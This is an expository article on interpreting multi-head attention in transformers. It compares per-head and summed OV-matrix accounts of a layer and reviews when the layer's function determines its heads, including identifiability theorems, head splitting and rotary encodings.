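# Interpreting multi-head attention: per-head and summed accounts of what a layer computes

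## What a multi-head attention layer computes

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of text fragments. Most current language models use one to predict the next fragment. A transformer alternates between attention layers, which move information between positions in the sequence, and feed-forward layers, which process each position separately. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the design for machine translation. Each attention layer contains several attention heads, which are parallel units with their own weights, and combines their outputs.

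Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse engineer neural networks, much as a programmer might recover readable source code from a compiled program. They can describe an attention layer one head at a time, or they can add up part of the heads' weights and describe the layer as a whole. The layer's arithmetic, which is mostly matrix multiplication, explains why these two descriptions can contradict each other.

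### Tokens and the residual stream

Text enters the model as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, the model looks up a vector of $d$ numbers, the token's embedding. Stacking the embeddings of $n$ tokens as rows gives a matrix $X$ with $n$ rows and $d$ columns. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model that researchers still use because it is easy to run, $d$ is 768.

Every layer computes an $n \times d$ matrix and adds it to the one it received. This running total is called the residual stream. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (Wang, 2026) describes the stream in GPT-2 small, where the vector at each position is exactly the sum of the token's embedding, a vector for the position, and everything that earlier components have added there. Components can only add to the stream, so one can remove information only by adding its negative. Interpretability researchers say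 that a head "reads from" the stream when it multiplies the stream's vectors by a matrix, and "writes to" the stream when it adds a result back.

Current models rescale each row before the attention layer uses it, so $X$ stands for the rescaled rows. Some models also add constant vectors (biases) inside the layer. This section omits them, as *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) does, because recent models such as Llama have none in their attention matrices.

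### One head

Head $h$ has four weight matrices. Three of them map each row of $X$ to a shorter vector of $d_h$ numbers (64 in GPT-2 small), giving the queries $XW_Q^h$, the keys $XW_K^h$ and the values $XW_V^h$. The fourth, $W_O^h$, maps vectors of length $d_h$ back to length $d$.

The queries and keys determine how much each position draws on each other position. The score for positions $i$ and $j$ is the dot product of the query at $i$ and the key at $j$, divided by $\sqrt{d_h}$. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that without this division, the scores would grow so large that training would stall. The scores form an $n \times n$ table, and the softmax function turns each row into weights by exponentiating every score and dividing by the total of the row's exponentials. For instance, if a row's scores are 2 and 1, their exponentials are 7.39 and 2.72, and the weights are 0.73 and 0.27.

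A model that predicts the next token must not look at it in advance. The causal mask prevents this by adding $-\infty$ to every score that links a position to a later one, which softmax turns into a weight of zero. Becker-Kahn (2024), in *Notes on the Mathematical Structure of GPT LLM Architectures*, writes the mask as a matrix $M$ with zeros on and below the diagonal and $-\infty$ above it, a convenient form. (The softmax formula in the same notes divides by a total over the whole matrix; the layer normalises row by row.) Put together:

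$$A^h = \text{softmax}_{\text{rows}}\!\left(\frac{XW_Q^h\,(XW_K^h)^\top}{\sqrt{d_h}} + M\right)$$

$A^h$ is the head's attention pattern. Multiplying the values by it replaces each position's value with a weighted average over the positions it can see, and $W_O^h$ carries that average back to the width of the stream:

$$\text{head}_h(X) = A^h X W_V^h W_O^h$$

A head's four weight matrices affect its output only through two products. The attention scores depend on the query and key weights through $W_Q^h W_K^{h\top}$, the QK matrix, which sets which positions the head reads from. The value and output weights enter through $W^h = W_V^h W_O^h$, the OV matrix, which sets what the head writes after reading from those positions. The head's output is therefore $A^h X W^h$, where the attention pattern $A^h$ mixes the rows of $X$ and the OV matrix transforms every row in the same way.

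| Symbol | Name | Shape | Changes with the input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ | token vectors, one per row | $n \times d$ | yes |
| $A^h$ | attention pattern | $n \times n$ | yes |
| $W_Q^h W_K^{h\top}$ | QK matrix | $d \times d$, rank at most $d_h$ | no |
| $W^h = W_V^h W_O^h$ | OV matrix | $d \times d$, rank at most $d_h$ | no |

Elhage, Nanda and colleagues based their analysis of small models on this separation in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (2021). They propose a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, saves all the attention patterns, and then runs it again with the saved patterns in place. In an attention-only model, the second run is a linear function of the tokens, because all the nonlinearity is in computing the patterns.

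Their one-layer models also illustrate what a single head can and cannot do. At the word "in", a head may attend back to an earlier "keep" and raise the probability of "mind". The QK matrix links "in" to "keep", and the OV matrix links "keep" to "mind". If the same head also attends from "at" to "keep" and raises the probability of "bay", it must also make "keep in bay" and "keep at mind" more likely, because its OV matrix acts only on "keep", regardless of which word the head attends from. Elhage and colleagues report that they often found such bugs in trained heads.

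OV matrices appeal to analysts because they are fixed. An attention pattern exists only for a given input, but anyone with the weights can compute the OV matrix $W^h$, the product of $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$, without running the model. Using the product to run a head would be inefficient, because in GPT-2 small it has 589,824 entries and its two factors have only 98,304 in total. The product also has a low rank, as *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) points out before comparing the OV matrices of different heads. Everything passes through a bottleneck of $d_h$ numbers, and $d_h$ is 64 in GPT-2 small, so the 768 × 768 matrix has a rank of at most 64. Analyzing the product also avoids an ambiguity in the two factors. Rotating the 64-dimensional space inside a head changes both $W_V^h$ and $W_O^h$ but leaves their product and the head's output the same. Wang describes this as a change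 to the head's "internal bookkeeping".

Other papers write the factors in a different order. Elhage and colleagues treat tokens as columns, so their $W_O W_V$ corresponds to $W_V W_O$ here and is its transpose.

### From concatenation to addition

Vaswani and colleagues used eight heads of 64 dimensions each in a model with $d = 512$. They used several heads because a single head averages with only one set of weights, which mixes information that might need to stay separate. Because each head is smaller, the total computation is close to that of one full-size head.

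They did not write the layer as a sum, though. Let $r^h = A^h X W_V^h$ be the result of head $h$ before the output weights, a matrix with $n$ rows and $d_h$ columns. The original formula sets the results of all $H$ heads side by side and multiplies the whole by one large output matrix:

$$Y = \text{Concat}(r^1, \dots, r^H)\,W_O$$

The concatenated matrix is $n \times H d_h$ and $W_O$ is $H d_h \times d$, so $Y$ has the same shape as $X$. Multiplying by $W_O$ only adds the heads' contributions together. *Toward a Theoretical Understanding of Transformer Attention* (2026) describes this step as mixing the contributions, which is fair but can wrongly suggest that the heads interact there.

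To see this, cut $W_O$ horizontally into $H$ blocks of $d_h$ rows. Each entry of $Y$ is a sum of $H d_h$ products. The first $d_h$ of these involve only the first head's result and the first block, the next $d_h$ only the second head's result and the second block, and so on. Hence

$$\begin{bmatrix} r^1 & \cdots & r^H \end{bmatrix}\begin{bmatrix} W_O^1 \\ \vdots \\ W_O^H \end{bmatrix} = \sum_h r^h W_O^h = \sum_h A^h X W_V^h W_O^h = \sum_h A^h X W^h$$

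For example, suppose a layer has two heads, with $d_h = 1$ and $d = 2$, and the rows of $W_O$ are (1, 1) and (2, 0). At some position, the first head's result is 1 and the second's is 5. Concatenating these gives (1, 5), and multiplying by $W_O$ gives (11, 1). Multiplying each head's result by its own row of $W_O$ gives 1 × (1, 1) = (1, 1) and 5 × (2, 0) = (10, 0), which also add up to (11, 1).

The equality is exact for any weights and any input. Elhage and colleagues used it to interpret the layer, describing attention heads as "independent and additive", and explained that the older form is faster because it uses one large multiplication instead of several small ones. They did not claim to have discovered the equality. Michel, Levy and Neubig had already written the layer as a sum over heads in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?* (2019), with a footnote calling it equivalent to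 the concatenated version, and Ferrando and colleagues credit 2021 work by Kobayashi and others alongside Elhage's. The equality is now textbook material, and *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) states it in one line.

The concatenated form is still used. The documentation for PyTorch, a standard software library for neural networks, defines the layer with it, and *Revisiting Transformer Layer Parameterization Through Causal Energy Minimization* (2026) derives the sum from it in an appendix. Each head already produces a full vector in the model's space, and the layer adds these vectors. McCormick (2025) warns that the single large $W_O$ leads people to misread this as a weighted combination of the head outputs.

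Writing the layer as a sum over heads lets an experimenter remove one head's term. Michel and colleagues multiplied each head's output by a switch set to 0 or 1 and turned heads off one at a time. Of the 96 encoder self-attention heads in a translation model, only 8 made a statistically significant difference to translation quality when removed alone, and for half of those the quality went up. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) used Elhage's form in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*. They averaged the outputs of individual heads over many prompts, added a handful of these averages together, and inserted the resulting vector into other runs of the model to trigger a task. *A3* (2025), a method for compressing attention layers, uses the same grouping. It treats each head as a linear layer with input $A^h X$ and weights $W^h$, and approximates each one separately.

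The heads are independent only in the sense that, within one layer, no head's output depends on another's. They all take the same input $X$, and later layers act on the sum of their outputs, so the effect of removing a head can depend on which others remain. Michel and colleagues therefore describe most heads as redundant "given the rest of the model".

### Where the summed OV matrix comes from

Software keeps the weights of all heads packed together. In a PyTorch forum thread, *Understanding MultiheadAttention parameters*, a user who wants the query, key and value matrices of an attention layer finds only two weight matrices among its named parameters, one for all the input projections and one for the output. Someone who wants to know what the layer does to the vectors it moves will naturally take the value part of the first, $W_V$, and multiply it by the second, $W_O$. In $W_V$ the heads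 stand side by side as blocks of columns, and in $W_O$ they are stacked as blocks of rows, so the rule from the previous derivation applies again:

$$W_V W_O = \sum_h W_V^h W_O^h = \sum_h W^h = W_{\text{sum}}$$

This product is the summed OV matrix, $W_{\text{sum}}$. The multiplication is correct, but the layer never performs it. The layer applies each head's attention pattern to that head's values before multiplying by $W_O$, and $W_{\text{sum}}$ omits this step. It therefore doesn't include the query and key weights, so two layers with the same value and output weights have the same summed matrix even if their heads attend to entirely different positions.

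Each head's OV matrix in GPT-2 small has a rank of at most 64, but the sum of a layer's twelve OV matrices can have full rank, 768. Multiplying the layer's full value and output matrices gives this sum, which looks like an ordinary square weight matrix and doesn't show which head contributed what.

In *Mimetic Initialization of Self-Attention Layers*, Trockman and Kolter (2023) examined the weights of trained vision transformers. They took the query and key weights one head at a time but defined the value and output weights, $W_V$ and $W_O$, as full $d \times d$ matrices. They found that the product $W_V W_O$, which sums over the heads, tends to have a negative diagonal. They then initialized new models with random weights chosen so that $W_V W_O$ was close to a negative multiple of the identity matrix plus noise. The full scheme, which also set the query and key weights, raised the accuracy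 of a small three-head vision transformer from 86.07% to 90.78% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. In a separate comparison, making the diagonal positive instead cut accuracy from 91.38% to 89.65%. The structure of the summed matrix therefore matters for training.

It is harder to say what that structure means for a trained layer, and Trockman and Kolter did not need to settle this because they were choosing starting weights. The identity matrix has full rank, so in a layer with several small heads no single OV matrix can equal a multiple of it; only the sum over heads can. If every head at each position attended only to that position, a sum of minus the identity would mean that the layer subtracts each token's vector from itself. If the heads attend to different positions, each subtracts a different part of the vectors at those positions, and the layer as a whole no longer subtracts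 each token's vector from itself.

Notation can hide the separate heads. *Small Singular Values Matter* (2024) writes multi-head attention with a single softmax followed by whole-layer value and output matrices. This is harmless in a study of the stored matrices' singular values, but taken literally, the formula describes a layer with one attention pattern and $W_{\text{sum}}$. PyTorch can also supply a single pattern, through an option that returns the attention weights averaged across heads. A user who combines this average with the product of the stored weights is using a fully summed view of the layer, possibly without intending to.

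The same sum exists for queries and keys. *The underlying structures of self-attention* (2025) notes that the product of the full query and key matrices equals the sum of all the heads' QK matrices. It is easier to see here that the sum differs from what the layer computes, because each head applies a softmax to its own scores, and the softmax of a sum is not the sum of the softmaxes. The value side is linear, so adding the heads' matrices there seems to preserve what the layer computes.

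The "keep" example shows how a summed OV matrix can mislead. A layer could avoid the bug by dividing the work between two heads. One attends from "in" to "keep" and promotes "mind", and the other attends from "at" to "keep" and promotes "bay". From other tokens, each head attends to tokens for which it writes almost nothing. This layer never promotes "keep in bay", but its summed OV matrix links "keep" to both "mind" and "bay", so an analyst who had only that matrix would predict that it does.

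The separate heads may not always be the right units of analysis. *When Is an Attention Head a Computational Unit?*, a study of transformers trained on a task whose correct computation is known in advance, raises the possibility that one function is spread over several heads and that its regularities appear only after their outputs are added. An analyst who looked at each head in isolation would then miss what the layer does. But the layer adds the heads' outputs after their attention patterns have been applied, while $W_{\text{sum}}$ adds the heads' weights without the patterns. $W_{\text{sum}}$ describes the layer exactly when all the heads share one pattern. In other cases, its relation to what the layer computes depends on how the patterns and the OV matrices vary together across heads.

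## When the summed matrix is exact, and what the layer's function determines

The summed OV matrix leaves out the attention patterns. The obvious repair is to put one pattern back, the average over the heads, and then work out what is still missing. Write

$$A_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h A^h, \qquad W_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_h W^h = \frac{W_{\text{sum}}}{H}$$

Every head's pattern equals the average pattern plus a deviation, and every head's OV matrix equals the average OV matrix plus a deviation. The layer's output is therefore

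$$Y = \sum_h \big[A_{\text{mean}} + (A^h - A_{\text{mean}})\big]\, X\, \big[W_{\text{mean}} + (W^h - W_{\text{mean}})\big]$$

Multiplying out the brackets gives four sums. One of them adds up $H$ copies of $A_{\text{mean}} X W_{\text{mean}}$, which makes $A_{\text{mean}} X W_{\text{sum}}$. Two more pair an average with deviations, and both are zero because deviations from an average always add up to zero. That leaves

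$$Y = A_{\text{mean}} X W_{\text{sum}} + \sum_h (A^h - A_{\text{mean}})\, X\, (W^h - W_{\text{mean}})$$

The first term is the summed view with the average pattern. The equation holds for any weights and any input, so the second term, the remainder, is exactly the summed view's error.

Statisticians know the same identity in another form: the average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance. The remainder is $H$ times a covariance, taken across heads, between where a head attends and what it writes. It tends to be large when the heads that attend somewhere unusual also write something unusual. With only two heads it shrinks to one product:

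$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(A^1 - A^2)\, X\, (W^1 - W^2)$$

### A layer whose summed matrix is zero

Suppose there are two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and two heads. At the second position, where both tokens are visible, head 1 attends to them with weights 0.9 and 0.1, and its OV matrix is the identity $I$. Head 2 attends with weights 0.1 and 0.9, and its OV matrix is $-I$.

Head 1 averages the tokens to (0.9, 0.1) and writes that. Head 2 averages them to (0.1, 0.9) and writes (−0.1, −0.9). The layer's output is the sum, (0.8, −0.8).

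The summed OV matrix is $I - I = 0$. An analyst who had only that matrix would conclude that the layer does nothing, whatever the attention pattern, because any pattern multiplied by a zero matrix gives zero. The layer's whole output is therefore remainder. The formula for two heads confirms this, since the patterns differ by (0.8, −0.8), the OV matrices differ by $2I$, and half the product of these differences is (0.8, −0.8).

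This layer measures how much more of the first token than of the second there is where head 1 attends and head 2 does not. If the heads exchange patterns, the output becomes (−0.8, 0.8), but the average pattern and the summed matrix stay the same, so no formula that uses only those two quantities can get the sign right in both cases. This case is not just contrived, because training can produce heads with opposite OV weights.

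### When the remainder vanishes

If all heads have the same pattern, every $A^h - A_{\text{mean}}$ is zero and the summed view is exact, however different the OV matrices are. Heads that share a QK matrix have the same pattern on every input, and an experimenter can also impose one pattern on all heads.

The summed view is also exact if all heads have the same OV matrix. The patterns can then differ in any way, because the layer applies the same matrix to every head's average and only the sum of the patterns affects the output. Suppose instead that there are two heads, and the second head's OV matrix is three times the first's. The remainder is generally not zero, but the weighted average $\tfrac{1}{4}A^1 + \tfrac{3}{4}A^2$, used as a single pattern with $W_{\text{sum}}$, still describes the layer exactly. A nonzero remainder therefore means that the plain average is the wrong pattern, but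 another single pattern may still be exact.

Differences can also cancel. Let four heads combine two patterns, $P$ and $Q$, with two OV matrices, $U$ and $V$, so that each pattern occurs once with each matrix. The layer's output is

$$PXU + PXV + QXU + QXV = \tfrac{1}{2}(P+Q)\,X\,(2U+2V)$$

which is the average pattern times the summed matrix. The heads differ in both respects, but knowing where a head attends tells one nothing about what it writes, so the covariance is zero. Cancellation can depend on the input too. Two heads may attend to different tokens, but if those tokens differ only in directions that both OV matrices treat alike, the remainder is zero for that text and may be large for the next.

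The last case occurs in every layer with a causal mask. The first position can attend only to itself, so every head puts a weight of 1 on the first token. The output at that position is exactly $x_1 W_{\text{sum}}$, where $x_1$ is the first token's vector. In the two-head example this gives (1, 0) − (1, 0) = (0, 0). From the second position on, the heads' weights can differ.

### What the summed matrix always describes

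The first position is the extreme case of something more general. Suppose that all the tokens a position can see contain a common vector $c$, plus something of their own. Attention weights add up to 1, so a weighted average of tokens that all contain $c$ also contains $c$, whatever the weights. Head $h$ turns it into $cW^h$, and the layer as a whole adds $cW_{\text{sum}}$. For the output at position $i$, with $a_{ij}^h$ as the weight that head $h$ gives to token $j$, this means

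$$y_i = c\,W_{\text{sum}} + \sum_h \sum_j a_{ij}^h\,(x_j - c)\,W^h$$

Any choice of $c$ works, for example the mean of the visible tokens, so the summed matrix has a precise meaning in every layer and on every input. It describes what the layer does to whatever the visible tokens have in common. The heads' separate patterns matter only for how the tokens differ. These differences are usually the interesting part, since attention exists to pick some tokens over others.

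Value biases pass through for the same reason. In a model that has them, such as GPT-2, each head adds a constant vector $b_V^h$ to every value. Averaging identical vectors changes nothing, so the head's output gains $b_V^h W_O^h$ at every position, regardless of the pattern. Over all heads the biases contribute

$$\sum_h b_V^h W_O^h$$

and one can move this constant into the layer's output bias without changing the model. Multiplying the full stored bias by the full stored output matrix gives the same number, so here the shortcut through packed weights is safe. Query biases have no such property, because they enter the scores before the softmax and can change where a head attends.

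### Rank and eigenvalues

The low rank of a head's OV matrix limits what the head can do. In GPT-2 small, at least 704 of the 768 input dimensions can affect what a head writes only through the attention pattern. A sum of full rank doesn't show this limit, but it still applies, since a direction that only one head reads moves between two positions only if that head attends between them. The rank of the sum can also be lower than that of any head. In the two-head example, each OV matrix has rank 2 and the sum has rank 0. In general, we can say only that the sum's rank is at most $\min(H d_h, d)$.

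Eigenvalues are easier to misinterpret. An eigenvector of an OV matrix is a direction that the matrix only stretches, shrinks or flips. When a head attends to a token that contains such a direction, it writes more of the same if the eigenvalue is positive and the opposite if it is negative. Eigenvalues can therefore seem to summarize whether a head copies or suppresses what it attends to.

For a sum of heads this reading fails. Consider

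$$W^1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad W_{\text{sum}} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

Head 1 maps (1, 0) to (0, 1), head 2 maps (0, 1) to (1, 0), and each maps the other basis vector to zero. Neither head copies anything, and both matrices have only zero eigenvalues. Their sum has eigenvalues 1 and −1. It maps (1, 1) to itself and (1, −1) to its negative, so it looks like a layer that copies one direction and suppresses another. The layer behaves that way at a position where both heads attend to the same token. But if head 1 attends to one token and head 2 to another, (1, 1) in the first token produces only (0, 1).

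Quantities that add across heads are safer. Each diagonal entry of $W_{\text{sum}}$ is the sum of the heads' corresponding entries, and the trace of $W_{\text{sum}}$, which equals the sum of its eigenvalues, is the sum of the heads' traces. Trockman and Kolter found a negative diagonal in the summed matrices of vision transformers. Each negative entry in the sum implies that at least one head had a negative entry at the same position, but it doesn't show that most heads did, or that any single head had a negative diagonal throughout.

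### Does the layer's function fix its heads?

A skeptic could object that the heads are an accident of how the weights are stored, even though the per-head view has so far looked correct and the summed view approximate. Another set of heads, with quite different OV matrices, might produce the same output on every input. A statement about "what head 3 writes" would then describe how the weights are stored rather than what the layer computes.

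Tran, Vo and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariant Neural Functional Networks for Transformers*, worked out exactly when two sets of weights define the same function for a single attention layer. They needed this to build networks that take another network's weights as input, for instance to predict that network's performance. Such networks should treat two sets of weights alike if they define the same function.

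To compare two layers, we can put the heads of both into a single layer and reverse the sign of the second layer's OV matrices. If the two layers compute the same function, the combined layer outputs zero on every input. The question is then whether heads in one layer can cancel each other on every input.

Write $G^h$ for head $h$'s QK matrix, with the division by $\sqrt{d_h}$ included. Theorem 3.1 reads as follows. Suppose that

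$$\sum_h \text{softmax}_{\text{rows}}(X G^h X^\top)\, X\, W^h = 0$$

for every sequence length and every matrix $X$. If no two of the $G^h$ are equal, then every $W^h$ is zero. In other words, heads with different QK matrices can never cancel on all inputs unless they write nothing in the first place.

The proof works by feeding the layer very simple sequences. Start with a sequence in which all tokens are the same vector $x$. Every head, whatever its pattern, averages copies of $x$ and gets $x$ back, so the layer outputs $xW_{\text{sum}}$. As this must be zero for every $x$, the summed OV matrix is zero. (For two layers with the same function, this step already proves that their summed OV matrices are equal.)

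Next, take one token $x$ together with $n$ copies of another token $y$, and look at the output at $x$. Head $h$ puts a total weight of

$$p_h = \frac{n}{n + e^{s_h}}, \qquad s_h = x\,G^h (x-y)^\top$$

on the copies of $y$ and the rest on $x$, so it writes $[x + p_h(y - x)]W^h$. Over all heads, the part with $x$ alone adds up to $xW_{\text{sum}}$, which is zero by the previous step. What remains is

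$$(y-x)\sum_h p_h W^h = 0$$

Because the QK matrices differ, one can choose $x$ and a direction for $x - y$ such that the numbers $s_h$ all differ. If $x$ stays fixed and $y$ moves away from it in that direction, doubling the distance doubles every $s_h$, and each head's weight $p_h$ rises or falls along its own curve.

Two heads are enough to illustrate the rest of the argument. Let $n = 1$, $s_1 = 1$ and $s_2 = 2$. The weights are 0.269 and 0.119, and at twice the distance they are 0.119 and 0.018. If $u$ and $w$ are the results of applying the two OV matrices to the chosen direction, then $0.269u + 0.119w = 0$ and $0.119u + 0.018w = 0$, and the only solution is $u = w = 0$. Tran and colleagues show that, with a suitable $n$, the same argument works for any number of heads, and that the direction can vary enough to force every OV matrix to be zero.

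Theorem 3.2 draws the consequence for the weights. It compares two layers with the same number of heads and assumes that

- the head dimensions are no larger than the model's width $d$,
- every QK and OV matrix has the highest rank that its factors allow, and
- within each layer, no two heads have the same QK matrix.

The two layers then give the same output for every $X$ of every length if and only if one can turn the first into the second by reordering the heads and changing the basis inside each head. Each head allows two changes of basis, one in the space that its queries and keys share and one in the space between its value and output weights. Neither alters the head's QK matrix or its OV matrix. The function therefore determines each head's pair of QK and OV matrices, but not the order of the heads or the bases inside them.

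The rank condition is used to recover the factors of a product such as $W_V^h W_O^h$, up to a change of basis. For the layer's function to determine the OV matrices themselves, it is enough that the heads have different QK matrices.

So the skeptic is wrong about a layer whose heads all have different QK matrices. Replacing those heads with the same number of others, with content exchanged between their OV matrices, would change the layer's function.

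### Splitting one head into two

The condition on the QK matrices is essential. If two heads have the same QK matrix, they have the same pattern $A$ on every input, and their joint output is

$$AXW^1 + AXW^2 = AX(W^1 + W^2)$$

The layer's function depends only on the sum of $W^1$ and $W^2$, so one can add any matrix $\Delta$ to $W^1$ and subtract it from $W^2$ without changing the function, as long as neither result has rank above the head dimension. Tran and colleagues state this as an unconditional corollary: for each distinct QK matrix in a layer, the function determines the sum of the OV matrices paired with it. When all the QK matrices differ, each sum contains one head, which gives the per-head account. The summed account is the opposite extreme, where all the QK matrices are equal and the only sum is $W_{\text{sum}}$.

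*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) uses this freedom to split a head. A head with OV matrix $W$ computes exactly the same function as two heads that share its QK matrix and have OV matrices $\alpha W$ and $(1-\alpha)W$, for any real number $\alpha$. With $\alpha = 0.5$, the two heads are identical and look redundant. With $\alpha = 3$, the OV matrices are $3W$ and $-2W$, and an analyst who inspected the heads separately might report that the second suppresses what the first promotes. This apparent suppression is an artifact of the split, since the two heads together still compute the single head's function.

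There is more freedom in choosing a basis when several heads share an attention pattern. Two 64-dimensional heads with the same pattern act as one 128-dimensional head, so one can change the basis across all 128 dimensions and then split them into two new heads without changing the layer's output. Each new head can contain a quite different mixture of what the original heads wrote, so heads like these should be described as a group.

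Bhattamishra, Shah and colleagues (2026) reached the same point in *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* by studying model theft. They ask whether someone who can only submit inputs to a model and see its outputs could work out its weights. For one head that outputs a single number, this is possible with a simple method. In a sequence of length one, the attention weight is always 1, so the softmax has no effect and $d$ queries are enough to recover the value weights. The softmax reduces to an invertible sigmoid for sequences of length two, and another $d^2$ queries recover the QK matrix.

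For several heads, they prove that the parameters are "not identifiable" in general. This is consistent with the uniqueness theorem of Tran and colleagues, because the counterexample gives all heads the same QK matrix and divides one value vector among them in arbitrary shares, a case the theorem excludes. Several heads are still harder to recover than one. Sequences of length one give only the sum of the heads' value vectors, and the output for two tokens is a sum of several curves that one can no longer invert. So even when the function determines the heads, there may be no known efficient way to find them.

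Bhattamishra and colleagues restore identifiability by assuming that each head's weights lie in a separate subspace orthogonal to the others. Inputs from one subspace then activate only one head's values, so the method for a single head applies. If real OV matrices were arranged this way, the warning about eigenvalues would not apply either, because the sum's nonzero eigenvalues would be those of all the heads pooled. They also ask whether one can always decide if two multi-head models compute the same function. For a single layer whose weights are known exactly, the corollary of Tran and colleagues lets one decide by grouping each model's heads by QK matrix, adding up the OV matrices in each group, and comparing the totals.

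### Which inputs, masks and models the theorems cover

The theorems are about all inputs and all lengths. Both parts of that matter.

Tran and colleagues warn that the key step of their proof can fail if the number of tokens is fixed. Suppose four heads have distinct QK matrices $G$, $-G$, $K$ and $-K$, and OV matrices $B$, $B$, $-B$ and $-B$. With two tokens, reversing the sign of a QK matrix swaps the two attention weights. The weights that the $G$ and $-G$ heads give each token therefore sum to 1, and together these heads write $(x + y)B$. The other two write $-(x + y)B$. The layer outputs zero on every sequence of one or two tokens, although no individual head does. With three tokens, the heads' outputs no longer always cancel, so the heads can affect the layer's output. For typical choices of the other tokens, the proof rules out only finitely many numbers of copies of $y$, so requiring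 all lengths is a milder condition in practice than it sounds.

Unrestricted inputs are a bigger assumption, because a layer inside a real model never receives most matrices $X$. The first layer gets one vector for each combination of token and position. Later layers get whatever the earlier ones produce, after normalization. Tran and colleagues describe standard layer normalization geometrically, as moving each vector into the hyperplane where the entries sum to zero and then scaling it to a fixed length. If $X$ contains only such vectors, changing what an OV matrix does to the missing direction, the one with all entries equal, never changes the output. The proof also doesn't carry over as written, because it moves $y$ along a straight line, which leaves the set of vectors with that fixed length.

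Causal masks are less of a problem. Tran and colleagues write their attention formula without one, so every token can attend to every other. But their argument uses only the output at $x$'s position. If $x$ comes last in the sequence, it can attend to all the copies of $y$ even under a causal mask, and the same algebra applies. Bhattamishra and colleagues use this arrangement, with the last token supplying the query.

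*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) is about position encodings, which models use to represent word order. The original transformer adds a fixed vector to each token to mark its position. This only shifts the inputs. Two layers agree on all inputs exactly when they agree on all shifted inputs, so the uniqueness result still holds. The same reasoning applies to learned position vectors, such as GPT-2's.

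Many current models use rotary encodings, which rotate queries and keys by an angle that grows with the position. The score between positions $m$ and $n$ becomes

$$x_m\, W_Q^h\, R_{m-n}\, W_K^{h\top} x_n^\top$$

where $R_{m-n}$ is a rotation that depends on the distance. A head no longer has one QK matrix but a whole family, one for each distance. In the 2026 paper, Tran and colleagues prove that heads are still independent if their families differ at one distance or more and contain no zero matrices. The function then fixes the number of heads and each head's OV matrix, as before. The proof is harder. It clears the softmax denominators and treats what is left as a sum of exponentials with polynomial coefficients.

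Rotary encodings make exact ties between heads rarer. A change of basis between queries and keys has no effect without them, but most such changes alter the scores when a rotation is applied between $W_Q^h$ and $W_K^{h\top}$, because only changes that commute with the rotation cancel. Two heads can therefore have the same product $W_Q^h W_K^{h\top}$ and attend differently to tokens at other positions. To find duplicate heads in such a model, an analyst has to compare the matrices with the rotation included at every distance, or compare the attention patterns.

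All of this concerns one layer. In *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant*, Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) describe it as an open problem whether the function of a complete deep network with softmax attention determines the heads in its layers. The one result they cite concerns models with a single head per layer and no softmax. They add that skip connections, which include the residual stream, make the problem harder because computation can then be shifted between layers. Tran and colleagues (2026) likewise mention no complete account of the symmetries across layers.

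At least one freedom across layers is well understood. If a model's normalization only rescales vectors, one can rotate the entire residual stream and adjust all the weights to match without changing the model's function. Theus and colleagues use this rotation to align separately trained models. It turns every OV matrix $W^h$ into $O^\top W^h O$, with the same rotation $O$ throughout. This preserves ranks, eigenvalues and traces, but not individual entries or the pattern of signs along a diagonal. This is not an obstacle for someone who has the weights and studies one layer in place, since the surrounding layers fix the basis.

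There is some evidence that the freedoms in Theorem 3.2 are the ones that matter in trained layers. Tran and colleagues (2026) reset the first attention layer of small vision and text models, retrained it several times with everything else frozen, and averaged the weights of two versions in varying proportions. Averaging the weights directly raised the loss, but the rise was only about 7–12% as large after they matched the heads and aligned their internal bases. Matching the heads alone left 62–91% of the rise across the four datasets. This fits the idea that retraining finds much the same heads in a different order and a different internal basis, though a low loss between two layers does not prove that their heads agree. When they retrained entire models on large datasets, the rise did not go away. Theus and colleagues, who also rotate the residual stream, however, report little or no rise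 between separately trained GPT-2 models.

### Nearly equal patterns

Tran and colleagues defend their condition on the QK matrices by noting that it holds almost surely, because two heads with randomly drawn weights have zero probability of having exactly the same QK matrix. This defense is not relevant to an analyst, because training does not draw weights at random and the practical worry is about heads that are almost the same.

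Suppose one adds a matrix $\Delta$ to the OV matrix of head 1 and subtracts it from that of head 2. The output changes by

$$(A^1 - A^2)\,X\,\Delta$$

The output doesn't change if the patterns are equal, which is the exact freedom described earlier, and it barely changes if they are nearly equal. For the same two tokens, (1, 0) and (0, 1), suppose head 1 attends with weights 0.51 and 0.49 and head 2 with 0.50 and 0.50. Setting $\Delta = I$ then shifts both OV matrices by an identity matrix but moves the output by only (0.01, −0.01). In the earlier example, where the patterns differed by 0.8, the same exchange moves the output by (0.8, −0.8).

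The theorem still holds in the sense that exact outputs on suitable inputs would distinguish the two splits, but outputs on that text, known only to within 0.01, could not. Similarly, when two explanatory variables in a regression are strongly correlated, the data determine their joint effect well but their separate effects poorly. How well the split can be determined depends on how the patterns differ on the inputs studied. Two heads with very different QK matrices may still attend to the same tokens throughout a dataset, and on that dataset they form a pattern group whose internal split is poorly determined.

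Imprecise outputs are a problem even with one head. For this case, Bhattamishra and colleagues give a guarantee that requires the output errors to shrink in proportion to the error allowed in the QK matrix. The output errors must be smaller still when the model is wider or when the smallest nonzero entry of the head's value vector is closer to zero. Bhattamishra and colleagues leave multi-head layers to future work.

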